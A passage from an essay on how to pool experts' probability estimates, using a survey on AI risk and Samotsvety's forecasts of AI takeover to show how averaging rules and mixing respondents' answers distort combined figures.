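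Another commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Bates agreed that the arithmetic mean was better for the coins, but weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts. The more important reply was that any single average is misleading here. Suppose a builder tells you that a bad electrician may have wired your house. If so, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise a 1% chance. It is better to find out who did the wiring, and then either sell the house or stop worrying, than to plan for the average.

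This is a good argument for investigating which steps are uncertain, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. Before you know who did the wiring, the fair price of insurance depends on the arithmetic mean. The analogy also assumes that each simulated product is the risk in some possible world, but each one mixes the opinions of up to six people.

Mixing experts' answers at each step can also make the combined total much lower than the average of their own totals. In one commenter's example with two forecasters, Aida gives each of the six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer draws each step at random from either of them, the average total is only 2.6%, because it will usually combine some of Aida's low probabilities with some of Bjorn's high ones. Averaging P(c) and P(U|c) separately makes the same mistake.

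Bates had named correlation between the steps as a major weakness of the method, but found only modest correlations in the survey. In reply to questions, Bates also calculated what happens if each respondent's six answers stay together:

| Way of averaging the products | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

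Mixing the answers therefore nearly halved the arithmetic mean, as Bates acknowledged, but the choice of average mattered much more. The low figures also depend heavily on a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

The 2.3% is also a reason to doubt the essay's claim that the answers were "quite internally valid". The essay based that claim on the similarity between the group's direct answer, 23.2%, and the product of the group's averages, 18.7%. But pooling each person's own product by the same rule gives 2.3%, a tenth of the pooled direct answer, so many respondents must have given direct answers well above the product of their own steps. Some may have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe, and a few tiny products could account for much of the difference. Still, this is the reverse of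 the incoherent median, because the group's averages roughly agree while many members' answers don't.

### Two figures from Samotsvety

In September 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates from 11 of its members. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070, and the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A later forum summary divided the second figure by the first and concluded that takeover makes up about two-thirds of the total risk from AI.

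A reader objected that the 38% assumes AGI and the 25% doesn't. Samotsvety had also put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81%. If takeover requires transformative AI, the risk of takeover given such AI is 25/81, or about 31%, which is a little over 80% of the 38% total. The summary's author accepted the correction.

The corrected figure is better but still fragile. The 38% is for AGI by 2070, while the 81% is for transformative AI by 2100, under a different definition. Replacing the 81% with the group's 73% for AGI by 2100 would give takeover a share of 90%. The 25% is also conditional on no other catastrophe happening before advanced AI arrives, and it has a deadline of 2100, whereas the 38% has a deadline only for AGI.

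For each question, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This adds a further difficulty, because the dropped answers may have come from different people on different questions. With only three people, this method gives the median, so it would reproduce the 71-point gap. The individual answers ranged from 4% to 98% for catastrophe given AGI and from 3% to 91.5% for takeover, so takeover's share of the catastrophe risk could vary greatly between members. Asking members directly would have been the simplest way to learn what share they had in mind.

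### What a report should publish

A report helps readers most by publishing each expert's complete set of answers, P(c), P(U|c), P(U|not c) and P(U), on one row under an alias. Readers can then combine the sets by any rule they prefer, which they can't do with separate lists of answers to each question. If the panel is so small that readers could identify its members, the report can give the pooled probabilities of the four joint outcomes instead.

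A report that gives a combined figure should also state the combining rule, the weights, the number of experts, and whether the researchers pooled the answers before or after multiplying. It should print the total implied by the combined conditional answers next to the combined direct answer. For A, B and C, a table of medians would then show 81.1% beside 9.9%, and readers would be less likely to mistake the medians for a typical expert's view.

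The researchers should summarize changes in risk separately, by calculating each expert's relative risk and then reporting the median and range. For the three experts, the median is 1.1 and the range is 1.1 to 9.1, so a regulator can see that the crux would matter a great deal to one of them and very little to the other two.
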